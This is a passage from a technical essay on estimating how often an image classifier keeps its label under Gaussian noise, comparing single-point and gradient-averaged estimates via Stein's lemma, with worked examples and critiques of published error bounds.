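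Although the derivation assumes orthogonal boundaries, the rescaled value with both margins at 0 or 1 is closer to the exact value for a correlation of 0.5 than to the exact value for orthogonal boundaries. This is because 1/(1 + Σ exp(−zᵢ)) is the exact probability that one score remains the highest when every score receives independent noise from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve. All the margins then share the noise in the winning score, which gives each pair a correlation of 0.5. This may help explain why Han and colleagues found that the shortcut worked on real networks, whose boundaries are far from orthogonal.

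For ten classes, the shortcut saves almost no time. In Han and colleagues' timings on an ordinary processor, the single-point estimate took 8 seconds for 50 images with or without it. With so few classes, the shortcut's main advantage is that it is easy to differentiate.

### Why softmax confidence is a poor substitute

Many systems report the softmax probability of the predicted class, 1/(1 + Σ exp(−gᵢ)), as the model's confidence. The shortcut uses the same formula, but with the standardised margins zᵢ in place of the raw margins gᵢ. Softmax probabilities would be a convenient measure of robustness if they worked as one, because a network produces them in a single forward pass.

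Han and colleagues prove that they can in one special case. Suppose the model is linear and all its margins have weight vectors of the same length k. Dividing the logits by a temperature T = σk before applying softmax then gives exactly the shortcut's value. (This holds for the printed version. With the factor of 1.702, the temperature would be σk/1.702.)

Softmax confidence generally lacks gradient information, which matters a great deal for estimating robustness. Multiplying every logit of a two-class model by 10 changes no labels, so the robustness stays the same. The single-point estimate also stays the same, because the gradient and the margin grow by the same factor. But for an input with a margin of 1, the softmax confidence rises from 0.73 to 0.99995. Softmax confidence also ignores the noise level, so it stays constant as noise increases and the true robustness falls. Adjusting the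 temperature for each noise level could correct the average, but with two classes it would not change the ranking of the images.

Han and colleagues compared softmax confidence with the averaged estimate of robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They found no strong correlation for a standard network. The correlation increased with the gradient penalty but was still mild for the most robust network.

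They also tested whether images with high and low scores look different. For each class, they took the 25 images with the highest scores and the 25 with the lowest, then trained a small network to tell the two groups apart. On CIFAR-10, the network classified 92% of test images correctly when the groups were based on estimated robustness, and 58% when they were based on softmax confidence. Guessing would give 50%, and with only 50 test images, 58% is within the range of chance. On CIFAR-100, with 500 test images, the network classified 74% and 55% correctly. Images with high estimated robustness tended to be bright, with an object that stood out from its background. The test shows that the two scores select different kinds of images, but it does not measure how well either score predicts the share of noisy copies that keep their label.

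## The case for averaging: how Stein's lemma gives the weights of a linear model

The single-point estimate uses the slope of each margin at the clean input x, but noisy inputs rarely land near x. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels and a noise level of 0.25, a typical noisy copy lies about 13.9 away, where the slope may be different. The averaged estimate, which Han and colleagues call the MMSE estimator (for minimum mean squared error), uses the linear model that best fits the margin over the noisy inputs. This regression problem has an exact solution, which Stein's lemma lets us write as an average of gradients.

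### The least-squares problem

Take one margin g and one input x. On a noise draw ε, a linear surrogate b + w·ε misses the margin by g(x + ε) − b − w·ε. We want the offset b and weight vector w that minimise the average of the squared miss,

E[ (g(x + ε) − b − w·ε)² ],

where E stands for the average over the noise.

Multiplying out the square gives six terms, and the properties of the noise simplify two of them. The noise has mean zero, so 2b(w·ε) averages to zero. Its coordinates are independent with variance σ², so (w·ε)² averages to σ²‖w‖². Writing g for g(x + ε), this leaves

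E[g²] − 2b E[g] + b² − 2w·E[gε] + σ²‖w‖².

No term contains both b and w, so we can minimise over each separately. The derivative with respect to b is 2b − 2E[g], which is zero when

b = E[ g(x + ε) ].

The derivative with respect to w is 2σ²w − 2E[gε], which is zero when

w = E[ g(x + ε) ε ] / σ².

Both b² and ‖w‖² have positive coefficients, so this is the minimum.

The offset is therefore the average margin over the noise, which differs from the margin at x when the margin is curved. The weight for input coordinate j is the usual regression slope: the covariance between the margin and the noise in that coordinate, divided by the noise variance σ². If brightening a pixel tends to raise the margin, that pixel gets a positive weight. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, solve the same problem for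 Gaussian noise with any invertible covariance matrix Σ. They multiply by the inverse of Σ instead of dividing by σ².

At the solution, the average squared error is Var(g) − σ²‖w‖². The first term is the variance of the margin under noise, and the second is the variance of the surrogate. The explained share, σ²‖w‖²/Var(g), is the fraction of the margin's variance that the surrogate accounts for. It is 1 for a linear margin and 0 for a margin with no linear trend over the noise.

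### Stein's lemma

The formula for w uses only the network's outputs, each multiplied by the noise that produced it. Stein's lemma gives a second formula for the same vector, which uses the gradients instead:

E[ g(x + ε) ε ] / σ² = E[ ∇g(x + ε) ].

The proof in one dimension takes a single integration by parts. Let φ be the density of the noise, which is proportional to exp(−ε²/2σ²). Differentiating it gives φ′(ε) = −(ε/σ²) φ(ε), so the factor ε/σ² on the left-hand side of the lemma can be absorbed into the density:

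E[gε]/σ² = ∫ g(x + ε) (ε/σ²) φ(ε) dε = −∫ g(x + ε) φ′(ε) dε.

Integration by parts moves the derivative from φ to g. It also produces a boundary term, the value of gφ at plus infinity minus its value at minus infinity. This term is zero unless g grows extraordinarily fast, because a Gaussian density shrinks faster than any exponential. What remains is

∫ g′(x + ε) φ(ε) dε = E[ g′(x + ε) ].

In d dimensions, we can fix the noise in every coordinate except j. The margin is then a function of εⱼ alone, so the one-dimensional result applies. Averaging over the other coordinates gives E[gεⱼ]/σ² = E[∂g/∂xⱼ]. Together, the equations for all d coordinates make up the vector equation above.

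We can check the lemma on g = 1 + ε³ with σ = 1 and x = 0. The first formula gives E[ε + ε⁴] = 0 + 3 = 3, and the second gives E[3ε²] = 3. The offset is 1, so the surrogate is 1 + 3ε. The tangent line at the clean input would be flat, because the slope there is zero. The variance of ε³ is 15 and the variance of the surrogate is 9, so the explained share is 9/15 = 0.6.

The lemma requires Gaussian noise, because no other density satisfies φ′(ε) = −(ε/σ²) φ(ε). Under uniform noise, the average gradient generally does not give the best linear fit. For example, with uniform noise of variance 1, the average gradient of 1 + ε³ is still 3, but the least-squares weight is the average of ε⁴, which is now 1.8. Han and colleagues' central-limit argument for other kinds of noise covers the normal formula for linear models, but not this use of the lemma.

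### Kinks, jumps and hard labels

Many networks use the ReLU function, max(0, u), which has a kink at zero and so no derivative there, but the lemma still holds. For g = max(0, ε) with σ = 1, the first formula averages ε² over all draws, with negative draws counted as zero, which gives 0.5. The gradient is 1 on positive draws and 0 on negative ones, so its average is also 0.5. The noise lands exactly on the kink with probability zero, so the slope the software uses there does not affect the average.

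Stein's lemma fails when the function has a jump. Let g be 1 when ε is positive and 0 otherwise. The gradient is zero everywhere except at the jump, so the average gradient is 0, while the noise-weighted formula gives 0.399. Integration by parts requires g to equal the integral of its derivative, which is not true of a function with a jump. The two formulas differ by the height of the jump times the noise density at that point, here 1 × 0.399.

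Agarwal and colleagues state the lemma for any function whose partial derivatives exist almost everywhere and have finite averages. This condition is too weak, because the step function meets it but violates the lemma. The lemma holds if g is also continuous and made up of finitely many smooth pieces, as a network of linear layers and ReLUs is. Such a network also grows no faster than a linear function, so all the averages are finite. Clipping noisy pixels to the permitted range before they enter the network adds only kinks, so g stays continuous, but rounding them to whole brightness levels would introduce jumps.

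Averaging gradients fails for models that return only a label. The indicator of class t, which is 1 when the model returns t and 0 otherwise, is a step function of the input. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so averaging gradients gives zero weights however many draws one takes. The noise-weighted formula still works, and its weights point in the direction where the share of t labels rises fastest.

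These weights should not go into the robustness formula, however. If a two-class model has a flat boundary one noise level away from x, its true robustness is Φ(1) = 0.841. When each noisy input is scored +1 if it keeps the label and −1 if it does not, the least-squares offset is 0.683, the weight vector has length 0.484/σ, and the formula gives Φ(1.41) = 0.921. The formula is wrong even though the boundary is flat, because it assumes linear scores. It is also unnecessary, because the offset alone gives the counting estimate, (1 + 0.683)/2 = 0.841, which is correct.

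If a model returns logits but no gradients, the noise-weighted formula gives a usable surrogate. It takes many more draws than averaging gradients, because each term includes the noise.

### The tangent plane of the smoothed margin

The offset b is the value at x of the smoothed margin, ĝ(x) = E[g(x + ε)]. Moving x moves every noisy input by the same amount, so the slope of the average is the average of the slopes:

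∇ĝ(x) = E[ ∇g(x + ε) ] = w.

The surrogate b + w·ε is therefore ĝ(x) + ∇ĝ(x)·ε, the tangent plane of the smoothed margin at x. With this, the averaged estimate for two classes is

Φ( ĝ(x) / (σ‖∇ĝ(x)‖) ),

which is the single-point formula with the smoothed margin in place of the original one.

We can also differentiate the smoothed margin by writing it as the integral of g(u) times a Gaussian density centred on x, then differentiating the density instead of g. The result is E[g(x + ε)ε]/σ², so Stein's lemma amounts to differentiating the same average in two ways. The noise-weighted formula works even when g has jumps because only the density needs a derivative. We can also use this method to derive a limit on the slope of averaged probabilities like the one in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*.

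As the noise level goes to zero, the smoothed margin approaches the original margin, and at any point x where the margin is smooth, the averaged weights approach the gradient at x, which is the single-point estimate.

Averaging also makes the weights more stable. In a ReLU network, the gradient is constant within each linear region and jumps at its edge, so a tiny change to x can alter the single-point weights abruptly. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the average gradient cannot jump. They state that if no gradient is longer than G, the average changes by at most G/(2σ) per unit of distance that x moves, but this constant is slightly too small. For g(x) = |x|, whose gradient is −1 or +1, the average gradient is 2Φ(x/σ) − 1, which changes at a rate of 0.80/σ at x = 0, above the stated limit of 0.50/σ. Applying the noise-weighted formula to the gradient gives the correct limit, √(2/π) G/σ.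 At σ = 0.25, moving x by 0.01 can therefore change the averaged weights by at most about 3% of G.

### Which classifier the estimate describes

The averaged estimate measures how often the original classifier keeps its label under noise, not how robust the smoothed classifier is. The two are easy to confuse because the formula contains only the smoothed margin and its gradient, but the least-squares problem fits the original margin on noisy inputs.

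For the margin g(x) = 1 + x³ at x = 0 with σ = 1, these probabilities can differ widely. The original margin stays positive when ε > −1, which has probability 0.841. The smoothed margin, 1 + 3x + x³, is positive for x above −0.322, so it would stay positive with probability 0.626 if we added noise to its input. The averaged estimate is Φ(1/3) = 0.631, which is 0.21 below the original classifier's robustness. The single-point estimate is closer in this case, although it is 1 because the margin is flat at x. The surrogate with the smallest squared error does not always give the most accurate probability, since squared error penalises large misses whether or not they change the sign of the margin.

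Han and colleagues say that their estimators approximate a smoothed classifier's output probabilities. These probabilities are the original network's vote shares, so the share for class t is again average-case robustness. It does not measure how well the smoothed classifier itself resists further changes. For that, Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, convert the logits to probabilities before averaging and compute a certified radius from the two highest averages, with a correction for sampling error. The offset b cannot be used in that calculation because it is an average of raw margins, which can be any size.

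### The algorithm

With C classes there are C − 1 margins, and each needs its own surrogate. The averages over all possible noise become averages over N draws:

1. Run the network on the clean input x and record the predicted class t.
2. Generate N independent noise draws ε₁, …, ε_N at noise level σ.
3. Run the network on each noisy input x + εⱼ and subtract every other class's logit from that of class t. Average each margin over the draws to get its offset bᵢ.
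4. Run a backward pass for each class on each noisy input, subtract each other class's gradient from that of class t, and average over the draws to get the weight vector wᵢ.
5. Insert the offsets and weight vectors into the multivariate normal formula, in place of the single-point estimate's margins and gradients.

Class t has to stay the same across all draws. If a noisy input gets a different label, its margin for t is negative, and the average must include that margin. Choosing the top class afresh on each draw would make every margin positive and hide the failures the estimate is supposed to detect.

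An offset can therefore be negative. With two classes, the margin at the clean input is positive by definition, so the single-point estimate can never fall below 0.5. The true robustness may be far lower if the input lies in a small region of one class surrounded by another. The averaged estimate can fall below 0.5 because its offset includes the margins at the surrounding noisy inputs.

Unlike the gradients at the clean input, the offsets and weights depend on σ, so each noise level requires new runs of the network.

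The choice of score still matters. For the two-class linear model with a margin of 2, a weight vector of length 4 and σ = 0.25, the true failure probability is 2.3%. With the logits, the averaged estimate is exact for a large number of draws. If we use the difference between the class probabilities instead, the averaged offset is 0.689 and the averaged gradient has length 0.926, which gives an estimated failure probability of 0.15%, about 16 times too low. The single-point estimate was about 160 times too low on the same scores, so averaging reduces the dependence on the scale of the scores but doesn't remove it.

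The gradients from the fourth step also allow a rough check on the fit. Delattre, Araujo and colleagues use the Gaussian Poincaré inequality, which limits the variance of a smooth function under noise to σ² times the average squared length of its gradient. Combined with the least-squares solution, this means that the explained share is at least

‖average gradient‖² / average of ‖gradient‖².

The ratio is near 1 if the gradients are nearly the same on every noisy input, and near 0 if they mostly cancel. For 1 + ε³ it is 9/27, or 0.33, but the true explained share is 0.6. With few draws the ratio is too high. For example, five gradients of equal length at right angles give 0.2, although they have no direction in common.

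### From signal processing to saliency maps

Engineers were using the same mathematics about three decades before the Charles Stein paper that statisticians usually cite for the lemma. Bussgang (1952) studied Gaussian signals passing through a component that distorts them, such as an amplifier that cuts off the peaks. He showed that, at every time lag, the correlation between the distorted signal and the original is the same constant multiple of the original's correlation with itself. That constant is the least-squares slope of the distorted signal on the original.

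Booton (1954) used this slope to analyse control systems with random inputs. His method, statistical linearisation, replaces each nonlinear component with the linear one that has the smallest mean squared error for a Gaussian input. A standard example is a relay that outputs +1 for positive inputs and −1 for negative ones. For an input with standard deviation σ, the equivalent linear component multiplies the input by √(2/π)/σ. Because the relay's output jumps at zero, engineers have to calculate this multiplier from the noise-weighted formula.

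Stein (1981) used the lemma in estimating the mean of a normal distribution in several dimensions. He wanted to know how large an estimate's error was without knowing the true mean, and the lemma let him replace a term containing the unknown mean with a derivative he could compute from the data.

Averaged gradients were first used in machine learning to clean up saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects a class score. Maps made from a single gradient tend to look speckled. SmoothGrad, by Smilkov and colleagues (2017), averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, which usually gives a cleaner map. The usual explanation is that the gradient fluctuates sharply over small distances, so its value at any one point means little.

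LIME, by Ribeiro and colleagues (2016), explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input, so it needs no gradients. Agarwal and colleagues analyse a simplified version called C-LIME, which adds Gaussian noise to continuous inputs, gives every noisy copy equal weight and fits an ordinary linear regression. They prove that C-LIME has the same expected output as SmoothGrad, which averages gradients. The equality follows from Stein's lemma.

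They also tested the result on small networks trained on three datasets: simulated points, financial data on Polish companies and records of online shopping sessions. The distance between the two explanations shrank as the number of noisy copies grew, and they judged the methods equivalent in practice from about 100 copies. None of these datasets had more than 15 input features. A linear regression needs at least as many noisy copies as it has unknowns, which is 3,073 for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, while an average gradient can be computed from a single copy.

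*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) places SmoothGrad in a broader family of methods that fit a model to samples around an input. These methods differ in how they draw samples, weight them and penalise large coefficients. SmoothGrad uses equally weighted Gaussian samples, squared error and no penalty. The linear model in *GLIME* has no offset b, but the best weights w are the same with or without it because the noise has mean zero.

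The penalty λ‖w‖², which LIME normally adds to the squared error to keep the coefficients small, matters more for robustness than for explanation. Agarwal and colleagues show that for C-LIME with isotropic noise, it multiplies every weight by σ²/(σ² + λ). The ranking of the features stays the same, so the penalty does little harm to an explanation. But a shorter weight vector raises the standardised margin. With λ = σ², the weights halve, and the robustness estimate for an input with a standardised margin of 1 rises from 0.841 to 0.977.

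Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, describe eight explanation methods as local approximations of a network, each with its own kind of noise and measure of error. In their account, C-LIME minimises the squared difference between outputs, and SmoothGrad minimises the squared difference between gradients. Matching gradients gives w directly, because the constant vector closest to a set of gradients is their average. It leaves the offset undetermined, because adding a constant to a function does not change its gradient. Han et al. suggest setting the linear model equal to the network at an input of all zeros, which recovers the network exactly if it is linear. If the margin is curved, the linear model's value at x could be far from the average margin around x, which the robustness formula needs.

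The same paper proves that no approximation of this kind can be good everywhere. If a linear model fits a nonlinear network well in one neighbourhood, there is always another where its worst error is at least as large as that of the best linear model over all inputs. To estimate robustness to a particular kind of noise, one should therefore fit the surrogate under that same noise. Tan and colleagues criticise LIME on similar grounds. On ImageNet, LIME's altered images differ from the original by about 0.7 times the length of the image vector, so the linear model describes a region far from the input it is meant to explain.

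These explanation methods use only the weights, and Agarwal and colleagues leave out the offset because it doesn't interest them. Han and colleagues (2024) use the offset in their averaged estimate, so a method for drawing saliency maps also gives a probability that one can check by counting.

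## When averaging is more accurate than a single-point estimate, and when it is not

The single-point and averaged estimates use the same normal formula with different offsets and weights. They agree when the margin is linear, so any difference in accuracy comes from curvature, which is the change in the margin's slope between the clean input and the noisy ones. Averaging corrects almost perfectly for some kinds of curvature, but for others it has no effect or makes the estimate worse.

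### What averaging changes

To see how far the offset moves, expand the margin one order further than the single-point estimate does:

g(x + ε) ≈ g(x) + ∇g(x)·ε + ½ Σ gⱼₖ(x) εⱼεₖ,

where gⱼₖ is the second derivative in coordinates j and k, and the sum runs over all pairs. Now average over the noise. The linear term vanishes. The product εⱼεₖ averages to zero when j and k differ and to σ² when they are equal, so only the second derivatives within single coordinates survive:

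b ≈ g(x) + (σ²/2) Δg(x).

Here Δg, the Laplacian, is the sum of those second derivatives. The third-order terms also average to zero, so the error in this expression is of order σ⁴.

The weights are the gradient of the smoothed margin, a result that *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) also proves, so differentiating the expression for b gives

w ≈ ∇g(x) + (σ²/2) ∇(Δg)(x).

For a smooth margin, the gap between the averaged weights and the clean-input gradient therefore closes in proportion to σ².

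The Laplacian sums the second derivatives over all input coordinates, so curvature that is negligible in any one of them can add up. For a colour image with 3,072 coordinates and a noise level of 0.25, an average second derivative of only −0.01 per coordinate gives a Laplacian of −30.7 and lowers the offset by 0.96. If the image's margin is 1 at the clean input, this drop removes nearly all of the margin.

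The expansion is exact for a quadratic margin, c + u·ε + εᵀAε, where A is a symmetric matrix. The offset is c + σ² tr(A), where the trace tr(A) is the sum of A's diagonal entries and equals half the Laplacian. The Laplacian is constant, so its gradient is zero and the weights stay at u. The two estimates therefore differ only in the offset, which can be computed by averaging the network's outputs. The gradient at the clean input gives the weights, so no backward pass on a noisy copy is needed.

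This is a little surprising, because Han and colleagues say they average gradients to get a linearisation that stays faithful at larger perturbations, which sounds like a claim about slopes. But averaged slopes matter only for third-order and higher terms and for kinks.

### Gentle curvature in many directions

Averaging does best on margins like this one, in 100 dimensions with σ = 1:

g = 1 + ε₁ − 0.01‖ε‖².

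At the clean input the margin is 1 and the gradient has length 1, so the single-point estimate is Φ(1) = 0.841. The squared length of the noise averages 100, so the averaged offset is 1 − 1 = 0 and the averaged estimate is Φ(0) = 0.500. The exact probability is about 0.504, so the single-point estimate is off by 0.34 and the averaged estimate by 0.004.

The correction works so well because ‖ε‖² varies little relative to its mean. It has mean 100 and standard deviation √200, or about 14, so the curved term has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.14. The network therefore subtracts nearly the same amount from the margin at every noisy input. It subtracts nothing at the clean input, which makes that a poor place to measure the offset.

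Halving the noise level to σ = 0.5 reduces the single-point estimate's error but doesn't eliminate it. The single-point estimate is Φ(2) = 0.977, the averaged estimate is Φ(0.75/0.5) = 0.933, and the exact value is 0.932. The single-point estimate therefore implies a failure rate of 2.3%, while the exact rate is 6.8%.

If the margin curves upward around the input rather than downward, the curvature raises the offset, and the single-point estimate can be too low instead of too high. With +0.01‖ε‖² in place of −0.01‖ε‖² and σ back at 1, the single-point estimate is still 0.841, but the averaged estimate is Φ(2) = 0.977 and the exact value is 0.978.

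### Kinks

The Laplacian formula does not apply directly to a ReLU network. Such a network is piecewise linear, so its gradient changes only at the kinks between linear pieces, and the noise crosses many of them. The second derivatives are zero everywhere else, so the formula would wrongly imply that averaging has no effect.

Averaging is more accurate for a one-dimensional margin that equals 1 + ε down to ε = −0.5 and then falls twice as steeply, reaching zero at ε = −0.75. With σ = 1, the exact robustness is Φ(0.75) = 0.773. The single-point estimate uses only the value and slope at ε = 0, so it misses the kink and gives Φ(1) = 0.841. Averaging lowers the offset to 0.802 and raises the weight to 1.309, because 31% of draws land on the steeper piece. The resulting estimate, Φ(0.613) = 0.730, is too low but closer to the exact value than 0.841 is.

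Unlike in the quadratic case, averaging changes the gradient here. Averaging the gradient also improves the estimate more than averaging the output does. The clean offset of 1 with the averaged slope gives 0.778, while the averaged offset with the clean slope gives 0.789. I would not read much into that ordering, since moving the kink can change it.

*SmoothHess* (2023), which studies how input features interact in ReLU networks, uses a second-order version of Stein's lemma to recover the missing curvature. It computes the matrix of second derivatives of the smoothed function as the average of ∇g(x + ε)εᵀ/σ². For the margin with one kink, this gives −0.352, the change in slope times the noise density at the kink, whereas averaging the network's own second derivatives would give zero. The noisy gradients already computed for the averaged estimate can therefore also be used to measure how strongly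 the margin bends over the noise.

### Strong curvature in one direction

The 100-dimensional example worked because the curvature was spread out. Now put all of it in one coordinate:

g = 0.9 − ε₁², with σ = 1.

The clean input is at the top of a ridge, where the gradient is zero and the margin is positive, so the single-point estimate of robustness is 1. The gradient at a noisy input is −2ε₁, which averages to zero by symmetry, and the averaged offset is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. With zero slope and a negative offset, the averaged estimate is 0. Both estimates are wrong, because the input keeps its label when ε₁ lies between −0.949 and 0.949, which has probability 0.657.

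The averaged estimate is also unstable here. If the constant is 1.1 instead of 0.9, the exact robustness rises from 0.657 to 0.706, but the averaged estimate jumps from 0 to 1. With a finite number of draws, the average gradient is small instead of exactly zero, and the estimate can take almost any value.

An exact ridge top is a special case, and the margin will usually have some slope. Adding 0.5ε₂ to the margin gives a single-point estimate of Φ(1.8) = 0.964 and an averaged estimate of Φ(−0.2) = 0.421, against an exact value of 0.612. Averaging is now more accurate, but both estimates are poor because no linear function can represent a label that changes whether the input moves left or right.

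The two estimates can also agree and both be wrong. In 100 dimensions, let the margin be

g = 1 + 0.1(ε₁ε₂ + ε₃ε₄ + … + ε₉₉ε₁₀₀), with σ = 1.

This surface is a saddle that curves up in half of its directions and down equally in the other half, so the Laplacian is zero and the offset stays at 1. The gradient is zero at the clean input and on average. Both estimates are therefore 1, although noise changes the label on about 8% of draws. Agreement between the two estimates therefore doesn't show that either is accurate.

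### When averaging makes the estimate worse

On the earlier margin 1 + ε³ at σ = 1, averaging has a larger error than the single-point estimate. The cube is nearly flat for small noise and grows rapidly for large noise. Squared error gives the few large draws most of the influence, which raises the slope to 3. The fitted line 1 + 3ε then crosses zero at ε = −0.33, whereas the margin crosses at ε = −1.

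The order of the two estimates depends on the noise level:

| Noise level | Single-point | Averaged | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.996 | 0.977 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.631 | 0.841 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.517 | 0.691 |

Averaging is slightly more accurate than a single-point estimate at a noise level of 0.5, less accurate at 1 and more accurate again at 2. Its advantage therefore doesn't always grow with the noise, even when the margin is fixed.

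### The same decisions with a different score

Whether a label is kept depends only on the sign of the margin. Applying an increasing function that maps zero to zero therefore leaves the robustness unchanged, but it can change both estimates. For example, both estimates are exact at 0.841 for the linear margin 1 + ε with σ = 1. Cubing this margin gives (1 + ε)³, which has value 1 and slope 3 at the clean input, so the single-point estimate falls to Φ(1/3) = 0.631. The averaged offset is 1 + 3 = 4 and the averaged slope is 3 × 2 = 6, so the averaged estimate falls to Φ(4/6) = 0.748.

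Averaging recovers about half of the loss in that case, but less when the input is far from the boundary relative to the noise, because the noisy inputs then cover little of the curve. For example, if the original margin is 3 + ε, the exact robustness is 0.9987. After cubing the margin, the single-point estimate is 0.841 and the averaged estimate is 0.885.

In practice, people convert logits to probabilities rather than cube them. This distorts the margin in the opposite way, by flattening it far from the boundary. In the earlier two-class example with class probabilities, the estimated failure rate was about 160 times too low with one gradient and 16 times too low with averaging. *NoiseGrad* (2021), a paper on saliency maps, suggests why averaging helps with such scores. In its experiments, SmoothGrad's recommended noise level of 10% to 20% was enough to push images across the decision boundary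 and significantly reduce accuracy. The average gradient therefore includes slopes from near the boundary, where the class probability is steepest. These slopes may be unwelcome in a saliency map, but they are the relevant ones for estimating robustness.

Logits are usually the safer choice because the last layer of a network computes them as linear functions of its internal features, while softmax adds a nonlinearity. *Just rotate it! Uncertainty estimation in closed-source models via multiple queries* (2024) uses this structure to relate the softmax probability of a two-class model to its vote share under Gaussian noise. It approximates everything before the final layer as linear, so the noise is still Gaussian when it reaches that layer. This approximation can also fail, since features are not linear in the pixels, but it avoids the added error of treating softmax as linear. One can compute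 the estimate from both logits and probabilities using the same network runs, and if the two differ by much, at least one is wrong.

*Adaptive Importance Sampling based Neural Network framework for Reliability and Sensitivity Prediction* (2020) presents Hasofer and Lind's approach of linearising at the nearest boundary point as the first-order reliability method. Its estimate does not depend on which score defines the boundary. For both 1 + ε³ and (1 + ε)³, the nearest boundary point is at distance 1, so the method gives the exact value, 0.841. But for the 100-dimensional margin 1 + ε₁ − 0.01‖ε‖², the nearest boundary point is 0.990 away, so the method gives 0.839, while the true value is 0.504. The slight curvature barely changes the distance to the boundary, but it moves about a third of the noisy inputs across it.

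### The explained share as a warning sign

These failures would be less serious if one could detect them. The explained share, σ²‖w‖²/Var(g), is the natural candidate for a diagnostic, since it is near 1 when the margin is almost linear over the noise.

For a quadratic margin we can work out the share in full. The linear part u·ε has variance σ²‖u‖². The curved part εᵀAε has variance 2σ⁴‖A‖², where ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared entries of A, and it is uncorrelated with the linear part. Hence

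explained share = ‖u‖² / ( ‖u‖² + 2σ²‖A‖² ).

The shift in the offset, σ² tr(A), depends on the signed sum of the curvatures, while the explained share depends on ‖A‖², the sum of their squares. A hundred curvatures of −0.01 shift the offset by 1 at σ = 1, but their squares sum to only 0.01, so the explained share is 1/1.02 ≈ 0.98. One curvature of −1 shifts the offset by the same amount but contributes 100 times as much to the sum of squares. Averaging corrects the shift in the offset but not the remaining error, which the explained share measures.

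The variance of the margin also suggests a rival estimate that needs no gradients at all. Take the mean and standard deviation of the margin over the noisy inputs, and report

Φ( mean / standard deviation ).

This alternative estimate treats the margin as normally distributed under noise, whether or not the margin is linear. Its standardised margin is that of the averaged estimate multiplied by the square root of the explained share of the variance. The two estimates are therefore equal when the margin is linear, and otherwise the alternative is always closer to one half. With several classes, one would use the means, standard deviations and correlations of the margins in the multivariate normal formula.

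The table compares the estimates on the examples above, all at σ = 1, and on one more margin with strong curvature in every direction. "Nearest boundary" refers to the reliability method.

| Margin | Single-point | Averaged | Mean/SD | Nearest boundary | Exact | Explained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + ε₁ − 0.01‖ε‖², 100 dimensions | 0.841 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.839 | 0.504 | 0.98 |
| 11 + ε₁ − 0.1‖ε‖², 100 dimensions | 1.000 | 0.841 | 0.718 | 1.000 | 0.728 | 0.33 |
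| Saddle, 100 dimensions | 1 | 1 | 0.921 | 1.000 | 0.922 | 0 |
| 0.9 − ε₁² | 1 | 0 | 0.472 | 0.829 | 0.657 | 0 |
| 1 + ε₁³ | 1 | 0.631 | 0.602 | 0.841 | 0.841 | 0.60 |
| (1 + ε₁)³ | 0.631 | 0.748 | 0.697 | 0.841 | 0.841 | 0.60 |

The estimate from the mean and standard deviation does very well in the three high-dimensional rows, where the margin is a sum of many small contributions and so is close to normal even when it is far from linear. The averaged estimate is slightly better on the two cubes. Since real images have thousands of coordinates, I expect the estimate from the mean and standard deviation to be at least competitive on networks, but Han and colleagues did not include it in their comparison. However, it requires the margins of the noisy inputs, which also give their labels, so one could simply count the labels instead.

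The explained share is a reliable warning sign at the extremes. It is 0.98 where averaging is nearly exact and 0 where averaging is useless. It is less informative in the middle, since the two cubes have the same share, 0.60, but errors of 0.21 and 0.09. A low share also does not prove that the estimate is wrong. For g = ε³, which puts the input on the boundary, the share is 0.60 and the averaged estimate of 0.5 is exact.

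A low explained share, s, is a good reason to distrust the averaged estimate, but a high share is much weaker evidence that the estimate is accurate. The surrogate and the margin can have different signs only when the leftover error is larger than the surrogate. Bounding the probability of this with Chebyshev's inequality limits the error of the averaged estimate to about 1.63 × ((1 − s)/s)^(1/3). At s = 0.98 the limit is 0.44, though the actual error in the first row is 0.004. The share would have to exceed 0.9999 for this bound to guarantee an error below 0.05.

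### The published error bounds

Han and colleagues offer a theoretical argument that averaging is more accurate, in the form of an error bound for each estimate. Both bounds concern quadratic margins with positive curvature, gᵢ = cᵢ + uᵢ·ε + εᵀAᵢε. The noise has variance σ²/d per coordinate in their statement, so that a draw has a typical length of σ instead of σ√d. To avoid confusion, call that length τ. Their bound on the error of the single-point estimate, Proposition 1, is

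k τ^(C−1) × the product over rival classes of λᵢ/‖uᵢ‖,

where λᵢ is the largest eigenvalue of Aᵢ, its strongest curvature in any direction. The bound for the averaged estimate replaces λᵢ with the gap between the largest eigenvalue and the mean one. Both are meant to hold as d goes to infinity.

The bounds rest on the sound idea that errors should grow with the noise and with the ratio of curvature to slope. But their formulas have two faults, which appear even in small examples.

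Start with two classes, where there is only one factor. The true margin and its linearisation can disagree about the label only if the linear part c + u·ε falls between −εᵀAε and 0. That strip is at most λτ² wide. The probability of landing in it is at most its width times the highest density of the linear part. The linear part has standard deviation τ‖u‖/√d, so the bound should be

0.399 √d τ λ/‖u‖.

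The published proof divides the linear part by τ‖u‖ and treats the result as having variance 1, but its variance is 1/d. The constant k, which the proof gives explicitly and the main text describes as small, is therefore missing a factor of √d. For the margin 1 + ε₁ + 0.01‖ε‖² in 100 dimensions at σ = 1, τ is 10, and the printed bound is 0.399 × 10 × 0.01 = 0.040. The actual error of the single-point estimate is 0.978 − 0.841 = 0.137, more than three times that bound. Including the missing factor, which is 10 here, raises the bound to 0.399, which holds. For a CIFAR-10 image, the missing factor is about 55.

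The published bound's other fault appears when there are more than two classes. The bound multiplies the contributions of the rival classes, so it is zero if even one boundary is flat. Suppose one rival has the curved margin just described and another has the flat margin 1 + ε₁₀₁, which depends on an additional coordinate. The exact robustness is 0.978 × 0.841 = 0.823, and the single-point estimate is 0.841² = 0.708, so the error is 0.115 even though the bound is zero.

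The mistake comes from treating the difference between the two probabilities as the chance that every margin lands in its strip on the same draw. A single margin in its strip is enough to make the two disagree. The correct step adds the chances, which gives

0.399 √d τ × the sum over rival classes of λᵢ/‖uᵢ‖.

Adding a rival class can only raise the sum, as one would expect. With ten classes, the printed bound scales as the ninth power of the noise level, so halving the noise would cut it by a factor of 512, which is implausible. The same change cuts the corrected bound by a factor of 2.

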